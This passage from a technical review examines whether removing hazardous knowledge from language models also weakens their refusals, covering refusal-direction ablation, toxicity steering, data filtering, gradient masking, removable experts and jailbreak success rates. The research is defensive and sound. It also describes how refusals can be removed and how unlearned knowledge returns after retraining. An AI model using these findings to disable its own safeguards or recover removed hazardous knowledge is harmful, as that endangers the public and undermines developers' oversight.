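With unlearning, the extra examples helped only partly. Qwen's cybersecurity score was 93% originally, 13% after unlearning without the examples, and 55% with them. Its bias score rose from 62% to 70%, and its privacy score stayed at 25%. Mushtaq and colleagues say the method can largely restore alignment, which fits the cybersecurity result in Mistral better than most of the other results.

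Fine-tuning separated the topics better. Mistral refused or deflected only 27.7% of safety requests, while its scores on the other topics in the table stayed near or rose above their original levels. The model could therefore comply on one topic and still refuse on others if its training included examples of both. However, fine-tuning also reduced general ability, especially in Qwen, whose MMLU accuracy fell by almost 9 points.

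Mushtaq and colleagues divided the refusal examples equally among the other topics, so unequal numbers did not cause the uneven recovery. They reported this remedy only for the removal of safety refusals. A developer of a security model would need to know whether it also works when cybersecurity refusals are removed, though that removal did less damage to refusal on other topics.

### Whether similar topics suffer more

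Mushtaq and colleagues also looked for a way to predict which refusals would weaken. Before changing a model, they recorded its activations at the last token of 200 prompts on each topic. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. If $h_i$ is the activation for prompt $i$ and $\bar h_t$ is the average for topic $t$, the topic's concept vector is

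$$c_t = \underset{\lVert v\rVert = 1}{\arg\max}\;\sum_{i=1}^{200}\big(v \cdot (h_i - \bar h_t)\big)^2$$

In Mistral, the cybersecurity vector at layer 5 had a higher cosine similarity to the activations for safety prompts than to those for other topics, while the safety vector was similar to the activations for all the other topics. This matched the damage from removing refusals. Removing cybersecurity refusals mainly affected safety, while removing safety refusals affected nearly every topic.

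The match is suggestive, but there were only two interventions. Removing refusals on each of the seven topics separately would give 42 pairs of changed and affected topics, and the experiment covers only 12 of them per model. There are also exceptions, such as Mistral, whose toxicity score fell by only 3.5 points after safety refusals were removed, although the safety vector overlapped with toxicity too. The correlation also cannot show that the similarity caused the damage, because the variety of the training prompts could have affected both.

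The vectors may not represent the topics well either. Subtracting a topic's average removes what its prompts have in common, so the analysis finds the main way they differ. Suppose two cybersecurity prompts have activations (5, 1) and (5, −1). Their average is (5, 0), so the concept vector lies along the second axis, even though what they share lies along the first. Similarity between such vectors could reflect prompt length or style as much as subject matter.

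The choice of layer adds further uncertainty. Mushtaq and colleagues chose layer 5 because *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* (Lee, Breck and Arditi, 2025) describes the early-middle layers as the place where models determine whether to refuse. But Lee, Breck and Arditi studied a different model, Gemma-2-2B, and acknowledged that they had picked layer 5 arbitrarily. They did find that features in that layer could cause refusals. Gemma normally answered a question about testing a new bacterium in the laboratory, but when they strengthened a feature for infectious disease, it refused and mentioned a potentially dangerous pathogen. Layer 5 can therefore carry topic information that affects refusal, at least in Gemma and on the three prompts they studied. Researchers would need to repeat the comparison at every layer to find out whether layer 5 is the right one for predicting damage.

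Similarity of topic may also matter less than similarity of task. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) tested this for emergent misalignment by training models on bad answers from one topic and one type of task, such as tutoring. The misalignment spread more to similar topics and to similar tasks, but the task had the stronger effect. Mushtaq and colleagues' prompts differed in both topic and task. For instance, their bias test requires a judgement about people in an ambiguous situation, while a cybersecurity request may require code. Comparing different tasks within one topic would help separate the two effects.

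### Increasing refusals on one topic

If refusals on different topics share components, increasing refusals on one topic should also increase them on others. Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-ΔΘ*, trained models to refuse more requests in one of five categories, changing only the components they had identified as important for refusal. When they did this for crime in Llama-3.1-8B, the model's refusal rate rose from 65% to 100% on a set of requests mainly about legal matters, from 67.5% to 97.5% on a set mainly about sexual content, and from 50% to 90% on health. Refusals of harmless prompts rose only from 1.2% to 2.6%, so the model had not begun to refuse everything.

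Training on health raised refusals of health requests to 80%, less than training on crime did. The difference may be a single answer, because all the health scores are multiples of 10%, which suggests a test of only about ten prompts. Still, training on crime was enough to make the model refuse many more health requests.

Kasliwal and colleagues also compared the components they selected for each category. When each set contained the top 20% of components, the average Jaccard index between two sets was 0.571, compared with about 0.11 expected by chance. They conclude that refusals on different topics rely largely on the same components. However, they used the same stock refusal phrases to select the components for every category, so some of the overlap may reflect the wording of refusals. A comparison with the components needed for another stock reply, such as a greeting, would show how much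 of the overlap is specific to refusal.

Components outside the selected set can also increase refusal. When Kasliwal and colleagues trained the lowest-ranked components, Llama's refusal rate on crime rose from 42.2% to 65%, while training the top-ranked ones raised it to 83.6%.

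## Competing explanations

Unlearning left refusal intact in one of the Llama checkpoints described above and eliminated it in another. Five explanations could account for such mixed results. Knowledge and refusal may share components, or refusal may depend on recognising the topic. Refusal may instead be a separate gate over knowledge that alignment leaves unchanged. Alignment training may reorganise how a model produces harmful answers. Finally, the apparent link between knowledge and refusal may come from the methods researchers use to look for it.

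### Shared components

A model has to represent more features than its activations have dimensions, so some features must lie along overlapping directions. Researchers call this superposition. If knowledge of hazardous biology overlaps with refusal in this way, or if the two depend on the same weights, removing either should damage the other, and the damage should increase with the overlap.

How much a feature overlaps with others may depend on how often it appears in the training data. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested this idea. (They are a different group from the Li and colleagues who created WMDP.) They defined the entanglement of feature $i$ as its largest overlap with any other feature:

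$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

Each $v$ is a unit vector in a feature's direction, so each product is a cosine similarity. They trained tiny models with 4-dimensional activations on sequences with 12 features. With 12 features in 4 dimensions, at least one must have an entanglement of 0.43 or more. Features from a source that supplied little of the data were more entangled than the rest. As the source supplied more, their entanglement fell sharply towards the other features' average of about 0.8.

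They then pretrained Olmo-1B, a small language model, on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. To reduce toxicity afterwards, they used steering, which shifts the model's activations away from toxicity while it writes. The table compares models trained on no 4chan text with models trained on 10% 4chan text. A higher loss on ordinary text means more damage to general ability.

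| 4chan text in pretraining | Steering | Toxicity (0–100) | Loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 41.4 | 2.60 |
| None | Weak | 36.3 | 2.63 |
| None | Strong | 19.8 | 2.88 |
| 10% | None | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| 10% | Weak | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| 10% | Strong | 2.6 | 3.23 |

The model trained on toxic text was more toxic at first, but weak steering made it less toxic than strong steering made the clean model, and with fewer side effects. Preference training with DPO reduced its toxicity to 27.5, compared with 38.9 for the clean model. When toxic text made up more than 10% of the training data, toxicity after steering began to rise again.

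These results fit the idea that a model represents a concept more separately after seeing more of it. But Li and colleagues measured entanglement itself only in the tiny models. Strong steering also raised the loss more in the model trained on toxic text, which would be unexpected if toxicity had simply become separate from everything else. Nobody has shown that hazardous biology behaves the same way. If it does, filtering most of it out of pretraining could leave the remainder more entangled with other subjects.

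The main difficulty for this account is that removing knowledge seems to damage refusal much more than removing refusal damages knowledge. If the two shared components, removing refusal should impair knowledge, but ablating the refusal direction barely changed models' MMLU scores or their answers to multiple-choice WMDP questions. The harm and refusal directions are also close to perpendicular in several models. Knowledge and refusal could still share weights, since pruning weights linked to refusal did impair the recognition of harm.

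### Dependence on recognising the topic

A model may refuse because an earlier step has classified the request as dangerous. If so, removing that classification should weaken refusal, and a model that no longer refuses should still classify the request as dangerous. Unlearning hazardous knowledge should weaken refusal most on requests whose danger only an expert would notice.

The steering experiments by Zhao and colleagues support the first two predictions. The toxicity experiment adds some evidence that recognition depends on the model's training data. Olmo-1B became steadily better at detecting toxic text as the share of 4chan text in that data rose. Simple classifiers that detect toxicity from its attention heads also became more accurate, but the average gain from 0% to 25% 4chan text was only about one percentage point. Most of the information those classifiers needed was therefore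 present without the 4chan text.

That small difference illustrates the main objection, that recognising a hazard may take very little knowledge of it, as in the earlier nerve agent example. The ILU-RMU checkpoint, which kept its refusals after unlearning, is consistent with this. If the objection is right, a developer could safely remove most of the hazardous knowledge even if refusal depended entirely on recognition. The prediction about expert requests, which matters most for unlearning, remains untested.

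### A separate gate over unchanged knowledge

If refusal is a gate, alignment adds or strengthens a step that blocks certain answers. The model should then store the facts behind those answers in the same places before and after alignment, while the refusal mechanism changes. The facts should remain in the model if the gate fails, and unlearning them should not disable the gate.

The comparison of base and post-trained models by Du and colleagues supports the prediction about training. Besides finding that facts stayed in the same locations, they copied activations between the two versions of a model. Activations from the base model almost always worked in the post-trained one, so the old representations of facts remained usable. Copying in the other direction often failed, which suggests that post-training also developed new representations. The direction that separates true statements from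 false ones hardly changed, and a classifier trained on the base model's activations was about as accurate on the post-trained model as one trained on that model's own activations.

Refusal transferred less well. The table shows how directions from three versions of Llama-3.1-8B affected refusals in the final instruction-trained version. The intermediate version had only been through supervised fine-tuning.

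| Source of the direction | Harmful requests refused after removing it | Harmless requests refused after adding it |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 98% | 0% |
| Instruction-trained model | 1% | 100% |
| Intermediate model | 36% | 98% |
| Base model | 95% | 8% |

The base model's direction had almost no effect on the final model, but it may have been a poor measure of refusal. The base model refused only 21% of the harmful requests, so the difference between its activations on harmful and harmless prompts may mainly reflect harm or subject matter. Removing the direction from the base model lowered refusals only to 17%. The direction could still affect refusal, though, because adding it made the intermediate model refuse 85% of harmless requests.

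Refusal also begins before alignment. *Base LLMs Refuse Too* (2024) reports that three base models refused 48% of harmful requests on average, compared with 90% for their chat versions. Both the base and chat versions refused about 3% of harmless requests. Removing the chat version's refusal direction from the base versions of Qwen-1.5-0.5B and Gemma-2-9B nearly eliminated their refusals. Alignment therefore seems to have strengthened a mechanism that these models already had.

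Recent base models may have learned to refuse from chatbot answers in their pretraining data. LLaMA-1-7B, whose training data predates ChatGPT, also refused about half the harmful requests, but removing the refusal direction barely changed its refusals. Pythia-12B, another early model, refused 13%. Some of these early models' refusals were claims of not understanding the request or being unable to help, so the rates overstate how often the models refused because of harm. Even so, alignment training does not seem to create the refusal mechanism entirely from scratch, and in some models the mechanism may have developed alongside the knowledge it blocks.

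Earlier research on toxicity had suggested a similar picture of alignment. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, applied DPO to GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019. They studied its neurons, units in each layer that write to the activation. The combined output of the neurons in one layer is

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i m_i(x)\,v_i$$

where $v_i$ is the fixed vector that neuron $i$ writes and $m_i(x)$ is how strongly the input $x$ activates it. Some of these vectors made toxic words more likely. DPO lowered the model's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208, but the toxic vectors hardly changed. Instead, small changes elsewhere shifted the activations so that toxic neurons fired less. Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO had bypassed toxicity without removing it. When they made a small further change to the weights, the score returned to 0.458.

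In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), including Lee, later corrected part of this explanation. In four models, including GPT-2 medium and Llama-3.1-8B, they set selected neurons in the original model to their activation levels after DPO. The 256 neurons most aligned with toxicity accounted for only about 2.5% to 24% of the drop in toxicity. The rest came from small shifts in a great many neurons. In each model, DPO reduced the output of just over half the neurons along the toxicity direction and increased it for the others.

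Such shifts can add up even when each is tiny. If 5,500 neurons each lower the toxicity signal by 0.001 and 4,500 each raise it by 0.001, the signal falls by 1 overall. Transferring the activation levels of all the neurons that lowered the signal reproduced between 85% and 121% of DPO's effect, depending on the model. The bypass therefore remains a possible explanation, but it seems to be spread across too many neurons for a developer to isolate it and leave it unchanged.

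Toxicity is also an imperfect stand-in for refusal. In these experiments, DPO trained models to continue a sentence politely, and they never had to decline a request. The results show that alignment can suppress a behaviour while leaving its source in place, as the gate account requires, but the behaviour was abusive language, not the recall of hazardous facts.

In May 2026, *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* combined the findings on stable facts, changed refusal directions and bypassed toxicity into an argument that unlearning needs different methods for knowledge and behaviour. Its method for hazardous knowledge is a version of RMU that compares the directions of activations and ignores their lengths. For toxicity, it uses the loss

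$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_{\text{toxic}}}\left[\sum_{i \in I}\big(M^{(i)}_{\text{updated}}(x)\cdot w^{(i)}\big)^2\right]$$

where $M^{(i)}_{\text{updated}}(x)$ is the activation at the last token in layer $i$ and $w^{(i)}$ is that layer's toxicity direction. The loss is zero when the activations are perpendicular to toxicity in every chosen layer. Separate directions were necessary because toxicity lay along different directions at different depths. In Llama-3.1-8B, most pairs of layers had a cosine below 0.5.

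The knowledge method reduced toxicity by only 2–3%, compared with 6–24% for the method designed for toxicity. This supports the claim that knowledge and toxicity need different treatment, but the number of layers changed may explain some of the gap. The toxicity method changed nine layers, and it also had little effect when limited to one or two. The paper did not measure refusal, so its argument that refusal and knowledge are different rests on a comparison by Du and colleagues that used harmless facts.

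A more basic objection to the gate account is that the gate needs a signal to trigger it. If that signal comes from recognising a hazard, and recognition uses some of the hazardous knowledge, unlearning could stop the gate from closing even if the gate itself is unchanged.

### Reorganisation by alignment training

Alignment may not only block harmful answers but also change how the model produces them, by concentrating the necessary processing in weights that are needed for little else. If so, the ability to produce harmful answers should be easy to separate from general ability in aligned models but hard to separate in base models. The separation should persist when refusal is disabled.

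Orgad and colleagues found this pattern in OLMo 3. With refusal disabled, the separation became strong only from DPO onwards. Du and colleagues detected new representations of facts after post-training, which is also compatible with some reorganisation.

The toxicity studies seem to suggest the opposite. DPO barely changed the weights of GPT-2 medium, with cosine similarities above 0.99 between the weights before and after training. Yang and colleagues also found that DPO's effect involved neurons throughout the network, whereas Orgad and colleagues could disable most harmful answers by pruning very few weights. As with the search for a safety subspace, both findings can be true, because the weights that training changes may differ from those the finished model depends on.

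The claim that alignment caused the separation is the weakest point and still needs to be tested in a controlled experiment. Researchers could train two copies of the same checkpoint further, for the same length of time, one on preferences about harm and the other on preferences about something unrelated, such as style. If only the first copy developed the separation, training on preferences about harm would be the likely cause.

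This account also explains less about unlearning than the others do, because it concerns how a model produces harmful answers. A model may reorganise its ability to produce them and still store the underlying facts as before.

### An artefact of method

Some of the apparent link may come from how researchers edit and test models. A coarse edit can damage refusal even if refusal is unrelated to the removed knowledge. A forget set that resembles the prompts a model refuses can train the model to respond differently to both. A model too damaged to write coherently may lose both its knowledge and its refusals. If this account is right, the link should disappear when researchers use precise edits, choose forget sets unlike refused prompts, and exclude broken models.

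The content of the training data can also determine how hard two things are to separate. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026) taught models facts about invented people and then tried to remove some of the facts. They varied only the texts that stated the facts. Some models learned each fact from its own short text, and others learned from paragraphs that combined several facts about one person.

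Wu and colleagues scored each attempt to remove facts by how well the model kept other facts as the target facts disappeared. A score near 0.5 means the model lost both kinds of fact at similar rates. Models that had learned each fact separately generally scored about 0.6 or more. When the facts to be removed shared paragraphs with facts to be kept, scores stayed close to 0.5 in all but one of the main comparisons. Results improved when the researchers removed everything in a paragraph, or when each fact in the paragraph had its own sentence.

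Facts that a model had learned from three paraphrases were harder to remove than facts it had learned from one text. But when every fact came in three paraphrases, including the facts to be kept, unlearning worked better overall. Differences in training data can therefore make the same unlearning method seem precise in one model and coarse in another.

The experiment used fine-tuned models and did not measure refusal, so applying its result to refusal is an extrapolation, though a plausible one. In safety training, a dangerous topic and a refusal appear together in the same example, much as two facts appear in the same paragraph, so a model could learn to connect them closely. This connection would be real rather than a measurement error, but it would reflect how the developer wrote the training data and might not exist in another model.

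Broken models are easier to identify. *Model Unlearning Objectives* multiplies a score for forgetting by a score for general ability. The ability score is MMLU accuracy, corrected for guessing in the same way as the earlier WMDP estimates, so a model at chance on MMLU scores zero overall, however much it has forgotten. Two of the paper's unlearned models, a Llama-3.1-8B unlearned with the paper's own method and a Mistral-7B unlearned with AdapRMU, had an overall score of 0.00 for hazardous knowledge. Both had probably lost their general ability, so a loss of refusal in either would not be evidence of entanglement.

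The methods used cannot explain all of the findings. General damage to the model is unlikely to have caused either the link between harm features and refusal features or the over-refusal that Dang and colleagues induced in Llama with little loss of general ability.

### Predictions and outcomes

The table sets the main prediction of each account against the results so far.

| Account | Main prediction | Results in favour | Results against |
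|---|---|---|---|
| Shared components | Removing either knowledge or refusal damages the other | Pruning refusal weights impaired the recognition of harm | Removing the refusal direction left knowledge almost unchanged |
| Dependence on recognition | Removing recognition weakens refusal, but removing refusal leaves recognition intact | Changing the harm signal changed refusals, while changing the refusal signal mostly left judgements of harm alone | One checkpoint lost much of its WMDP score and kept its refusals, though it may still have recognised the requests |
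| Separate gate | Facts stay in place while refusal changes | Fact storage was stable across post-training, and models chose correct answers to questions they refused in open form | Some base models already refuse, and pruning refusal weights also affected recognition |
| Reorganisation | Harmful answers become separable through alignment | In OLMo 3, separation with refusal disabled became strong after DPO | None directly, but no controlled experiment shows that alignment was the cause |
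| Artefact of method | The link disappears with precise edits in working models | Cleaner refusal directions had fewer side effects, and some unlearned models were broken | Harm features affected refusal more than random features did |

Several of these accounts can be true at once. A gate over unchanged knowledge could take its input from a step that recognises danger, which would make both the gate and dependence accounts correct. Alignment could also reorganise how the model produces harmful answers without affecting either. Some results could come from faulty methods and others from a real connection.

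Shared components are harder to combine with a strictly separate gate. A looser combination is possible if hazardous knowledge and refusal use separate directions in the activations but share some weights. Sharing and dependence can also occur together. For example, hazardous knowledge might share components with recognition, and refusal might depend on recognition.

A loss of refusal after unlearning cannot distinguish sharing from dependence, because both predict it. To separate them, researchers could restore only the harm signal. They would need an unlearned model that has kept its general ability but refuses fewer hazardous requests than before. For each request, they would measure the harm signal in the original model and bring the signal in the unlearned model back to that strength, at a layer before refusal forms. If $R$ is the refusal rate, the share of lost refusals that returns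 is

$$\rho = \frac{R_{\text{restored}} - R_{\text{unlearned}}}{R_{\text{original}} - R_{\text{unlearned}}}$$

If refusal depends on recognition, $\rho$ should be close to 1, because the refusal step still works and is missing only its input. If unlearning damaged components that refusal shares with knowledge, $\rho$ should be close to 0. Suppose the refusal rate fell from 90% to 50%. A recovery to 86% would give a $\rho$ of 0.9 and support the first explanation, while a recovery to 54% would give 0.1 and support the second. An intermediate value would suggest that both contribute.

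The restored signal must not exceed its original strength, because a stronger one might force a refusal even through a damaged step. Adding a random vector of the same length would show whether any disturbance has the same effect. The test should also include requests whose danger only an expert would notice, because the harm signal may survive unlearning on plainly worded requests, leaving nothing to restore.

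## Removing knowledge while keeping refusal

A developer can remove hazardous knowledge before or after training a model to refuse. Removing it first cannot damage refusals the model has not yet learned, but the developer must then teach refusal to a model with less knowledge of the dangers. A developer who removes it afterward has to keep the existing refusals intact. Researchers have developed methods for both but have rarely measured knowledge and refusal in the same model.

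### Filtering the pretraining data

O'Brien and colleagues filtered their pretraining data in one or two stages. They used a language model to list key terms from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology, and kept every training document that contained fewer than two of these terms. In the optional second stage, a small classifier reviewed the remaining 8% or so and returned the harmless documents to the training data. The classifier used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

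The strictest version skipped the classifier and discarded every document with two or more listed terms. It removed 9.36% of documents in the last stage of training, while the version that had the classifier review those documents removed 4.96%. The strict filter therefore also removed harmless text about dangerous subjects, which could have taught the model that a pathogen is dangerous without explaining how to make it more dangerous. O'Brien and colleagues did not measure whether losing this text affects refusal, since their models had no instruction training.

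One study compared filtering pretraining data with circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining. Circuit breaking trains a model so that its activations on hazardous text become perpendicular to what they were before, while its activations on harmless text stay the same. It lowered multiple-choice scores somewhat more than filtering did. But after further training on ordinary Wikipedia text, the circuit-broken models soon regained hazardous knowledge, while the filtered models' scores did not change. A developer could therefore probably train a filtered model to refuse without bringing the knowledge back.

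When the prompt included a passage containing the answer, filtered models could use the passage, but models with circuit breaking mostly could not. None of the models withstood such passages after further training on hazardous text. O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding deliberately false biology to the training data. This did not improve on filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps by helping them exploit hints in the questions.

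### Confining knowledge to removable parameters

Filtering depends on accurate labels, which are hard to get for hundreds of millions of documents. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, note that the classifier from the filtering study found 98% of hazardous documents with a precision of 44%, so more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. To make removal less sensitive to labeling errors, they developed selective gradient masking, the technique behind the models with graded separation described earlier. It reserves some attention heads and neurons for the hazardous subject and treats training examples in three ways.

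| Training example | What happens during training | Parameters updated |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled hazardous | The whole model processes the text, but the gradients of the general parameters are set to zero | Reserved only |
| Labelled harmless | The reserved parameters are set to zero while the model processes the text | General only |
| Unlabelled or uncertain | Ordinary training | Both |

If $\theta_{\text{forget}}$ are the reserved parameters and $\theta_{\text{retain}}$ the general ones, a hazardous example changes the model only through the gradient

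$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = \{\nabla_{\theta_{\text{forget}}}\mathcal{L},\; 0\}$$

The harmless examples train the general parameters to work without the reserved ones. After training, the developer sets $\theta_{\text{forget}}$ to zero, which removes what those parameters learned.

Hazardous text that the classifier misses goes through ordinary training, so the general parameters could learn from it too. Shilov and colleagues measured gradient sizes and found that such text mainly updated the reserved parameters. Once these parameters begin to specialise in a subject, they seem to absorb more of it, even from unlabelled text.

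To test this, they trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. They left a growing share of the Spanish stories unlabelled. With filtering, the model learned Spanish quickly once even a few Spanish stories remained in the training data. With masking, removal weakened more slowly as the unlabelled share grew, though the model's English was slightly worse than with filtering. Less Spanish leaked into the general parameters as model size increased from 8 million to 64 million.

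They then removed knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. At the same loss on other subjects, masking left the model worse at biology than filtering did. This held whether the filter removed only biology articles or also those on medicine, chemistry and the environment. Masking needed about 6% more computation to reach the same general ability.

Shilov and colleagues also retrained the models on biology to see how quickly they relearned it. The masked model needed 92 million tokens of biology text to return to the level of an ordinary model, the filtered models needed 85 million and 92 million, and a model unlearned with RMU needed 13 million. Masking was therefore about as durable as filtering, but the experiment measured loss on text, so it does not show whether a model would refuse a request.

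### Moving knowledge into removable experts

Both methods require a developer to pretrain from scratch. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method, REX, for models that are already pretrained. It works on mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many small networks called experts. A router selects a few experts to process each token. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, one of three models in the study, has 256 experts per layer and routes each token to eight of them.

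REX first adds eight experts to each layer. It copies them from the existing experts that the router selects more often for hazardous text than for general text, and weakens the originals. Further training then moves the knowledge into the copies. Hazardous text updates only the new experts and general text only the old ones, while the router learns from both. The full training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{mass}} + \lambda_r\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}}$$

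$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$ is the usual loss for predicting the next token. Let $\bar z$ be the average share of the routing weight that goes to the new experts, and let $[a]_+$ mean $a$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The second term is then $\lambda_h[\tau_h-\bar z]_+$ for hazardous text and $\lambda_s[\bar z-\tau_s]_+$ for general text. It penalises the model when hazardous text uses the new experts less than a minimum share $\tau_h$, or when general text uses them more than a maximum share $\tau_s$. But an expert can be selected even if it receives little weight, so the third term controls selection directly:

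$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} = \mathbb{E}_{t \in D_{\text{general}}}\big[\max\big(0,\ \delta-(s_K-h_{\max})\big)\big]$$

Here $h_{\max}$ is the router's highest score for any new expert, and $s_K$ is the lowest score among the old experts it would select. The term is zero when every new expert scores below $s_K$ by at least the margin $\delta$.

The developer then removes the new experts and applies a light version of RMU to the remaining model. For instruction training, the developer puts the experts back, trains the full model, and removes the experts again before release. Trusted users can receive the full version. The table shows scores on the biology questions of WMDP before and after 250 million tokens of ordinary instruction training.

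| Model | Original | REX, before | REX, after | RMU, before | RMU, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 83.2% | 32.4% | 42.8% | 44.1% | 78.3% |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4% | 29.6% | 55.0% | 37.4% | 82.0% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 78.9% | 33.6% | 41.3% | 29.2% | 60.8% |

REX kept the scores much lower than RMU did, but the comparison is biased towards REX. Jin and colleagues trained the RMU models directly, but trained the REX models with the hazardous experts attached and removed those experts afterwards. The result shows that a developer can train a model without restoring the knowledge to the public version. Someone who downloads the public version and trains it further might get a different result, because that version no longer has the experts that absorbed the relearned knowledge.

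Removing the new experts also removed only part of the hazardous knowledge. In Intern-S2, it lowered the biology score to 64.3%, and the RMU step then lowered it to 29.6%. Removing the same number of randomly chosen experts left the score at 78.9%, so the new experts did hold some of the hazardous knowledge.

Removing hazardous biology knowledge also lowered accuracy in related subjects. Ten biology and health subjects make up 15% of MMLU questions but accounted for 57% to 75% of the lost accuracy. In Qwen3.5, MMLU accuracy fell from 82.4% to 77.2%, which implies a drop of roughly 20 to 26 points in those ten subjects and about two points elsewhere. RMU did similar damage to these subjects in Gemma, where it removed about as much hazardous knowledge. Harmless and hazardous biology therefore seem hard to separate with either method.

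The study's tests cover knowledge, reasoning and instruction following, but not refusal. This is an important gap because the method could weaken refusal. Jin and colleagues attribute the method's durability to the router, which sends text about the hazardous subject to the new experts, so that these experts absorb what the model learns from it. Refusal training includes requests about pathogens, and the router might send those to the same experts. The model could then learn to refuse such requests partly through parameters that the developer removes before release. Comparing how the full and public versions refuse hazardous biology requests would show whether this happens.

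### Unlearning harmful answers in an aligned model

The remaining methods start from models that already refuse. Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment via Constrained Knowledge Unlearning*, wanted aligned models to resist jailbreaks by forgetting harmful knowledge. Their method, CKU, first finds the weights that matter for ordinary instructions, using the same importance score that Wei and colleagues used for pruning. It freezes the top-ranked weights, 80% of those in the chosen layers, and trains the rest with

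$$\mathcal{L} = \max(0,\ \lambda + \mathcal{L}_f), \qquad \mathcal{L}_f = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_{\text{forget}}}\Big[\sum_i \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})\Big]$$

$\mathcal{L}_f$ is the log probability of a harmful answer $y$ to a request $x$, so lowering it is gradient ascent. The outer function stops training once the answers are unlikely enough, which prevents the collapse that gradient ascent can cause. The formula sums the log probabilities of an answer's tokens, but the results are more consistent with a per-token average, since the model did not change when $\lambda$ was below 1. If the loss is averaged, the recommended $\lambda$ of 1.5 stops training when the typical probability of a harmful token has fallen to about 22%.

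CKU protects general ability without specifically protecting refusal, but refusals increased. When an aligned model becomes less likely to give a harmful answer, a refusal is one of its most likely alternatives. On new requests about subjects similar to those in training, one type of jailbreak succeeded 24.5% of the time against Llama-3-8B-Instruct before CKU and 9.8% afterwards. In the hardest test, the success rate fell only from 91% to 69%. Average accuracy on general benchmarks hardly changed, going from 61.24 to 61.18.

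These figures do not show that the model lost knowledge. The forget set consisted of harmful answers to 520 requests, and the main experiments did not include WMDP or a similar test of hazardous knowledge. A jailbreak counted as successful if the reply contained none of a list of refusal phrases, so a model could improve its score by refusing more often, without losing any knowledge. The main experiments also did not test over-refusal or the effects of further training.

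### Blocking new suppressors

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment*, argue that unlearned knowledge often returns because the model has only learned to suppress it. Parameters that previously did not contribute to the harmful output begin to work against it, and a little further training disrupts them. Their method, FDCU, tries to prevent this by limiting which parameters may change. The update to the parameters is

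$$\Delta\theta \approx M_1 \odot M_2 \odot \nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}, \qquad M_1 = \frac{1}{1+\alpha f}, \qquad M_2 = \frac{1}{1+\beta h}$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the entries one by one. The gradient $\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}$ points towards forgetting. In $M_1$, the number $f$ measures how sensitive the model's performance on harmless data is to a parameter, so important parameters change less.

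$M_2$ limits the suppressors. For each parameter $\theta_i$, the method calculates

$$A_i = \theta_i\,\frac{\partial \log p(y \mid x)}{\partial \theta_i}$$

which is positive if the parameter helps produce the harmful output $y$. This is the signed score that Orgad and colleagues used for pruning, with the sign reversed. If $A_i$ is zero or negative, then $h = 1$, and otherwise $h = 0$. The chosen $\beta$ was 20, so parameters that do not support the harmful output receive 1/21 of their normal update. They can still change, but only slowly.

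Separate experiments tested the method on knowledge and refusal. For knowledge, training used a loss from an earlier method, CIR, to disrupt the activations behind hazardous facts. For refusal, it used gradient ascent on harmful responses, as CKU does. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Retraining used part of the forget set, and the refusal rates are for harmful requests combined with jailbreaks.

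| Method | WMDP biology, after unlearning | WMDP biology, after retraining | Refusal rate, after unlearning | Refusal rate, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | — | — | 79.6% | 70.7% |
| Gradient ascent | 37.6% | 52.4% | 86.9% | 78.6% |
| CKU | — | — | 93.5% | 80.3% |
| CIR | 32.4% | 33.4% | 93.0% | 91.5% |
| FDCU | 31.9% | 32.5% | 93.9% | 91.7% |

FDCU kept both hazardous knowledge and refusal stable under retraining, but so did CIR, whose loss FDCU borrows in the knowledge experiment. The two differ by a point or less. The evidence for blocking suppressors is better in Qwen2.5-3B, where the refusal rate fell from 91.0% to 88.6% after retraining with the block and from 90.5% to 81.2% without it.

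The retraining was also fairly mild, because it changed only small matrices added to the attention layers, so it is unclear whether the knowledge would stay suppressed under the heavier training that restored it in the RMU models.

The two halves of the table come from different training runs. The study reports no refusal rates for the models with low WMDP scores and no WMDP scores for the models with high refusal rates, so it does not show that one model can lose hazardous knowledge and keep refusing. Refusal phrases are again an imperfect measure. In a published example, the retrained model's reply to a harmful request counts as a refusal, but it is confused about who is speaking and what the user wants.

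### Joining erasure and refusal

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishable Deletion*, tried to make forgetting itself trigger a refusal. They trained a model so that its output scores look different on forgotten and retained content, and replaced its answer with a standard refusal whenever the scores indicated that the content had been forgotten. They measured the difference with free energy:

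$$E(x, y_{<i}) = -T\log\sum_{v} e^{z_v/T}$$

where $z_v$ is the model's raw score for each token $v$ in its vocabulary and $T$ is a constant. High scores give low energy, which Yang and colleagues interpret as a sign that the model has a confident answer. Training minimises the ordinary loss on retained text plus $\lambda$ times

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{energy}} = \mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{forget}}}\sum_i \max(m_u^i - E,\ 0)^2 + \mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{retain}}}\sum_j \max(E - m_r^j,\ 0)^2$$

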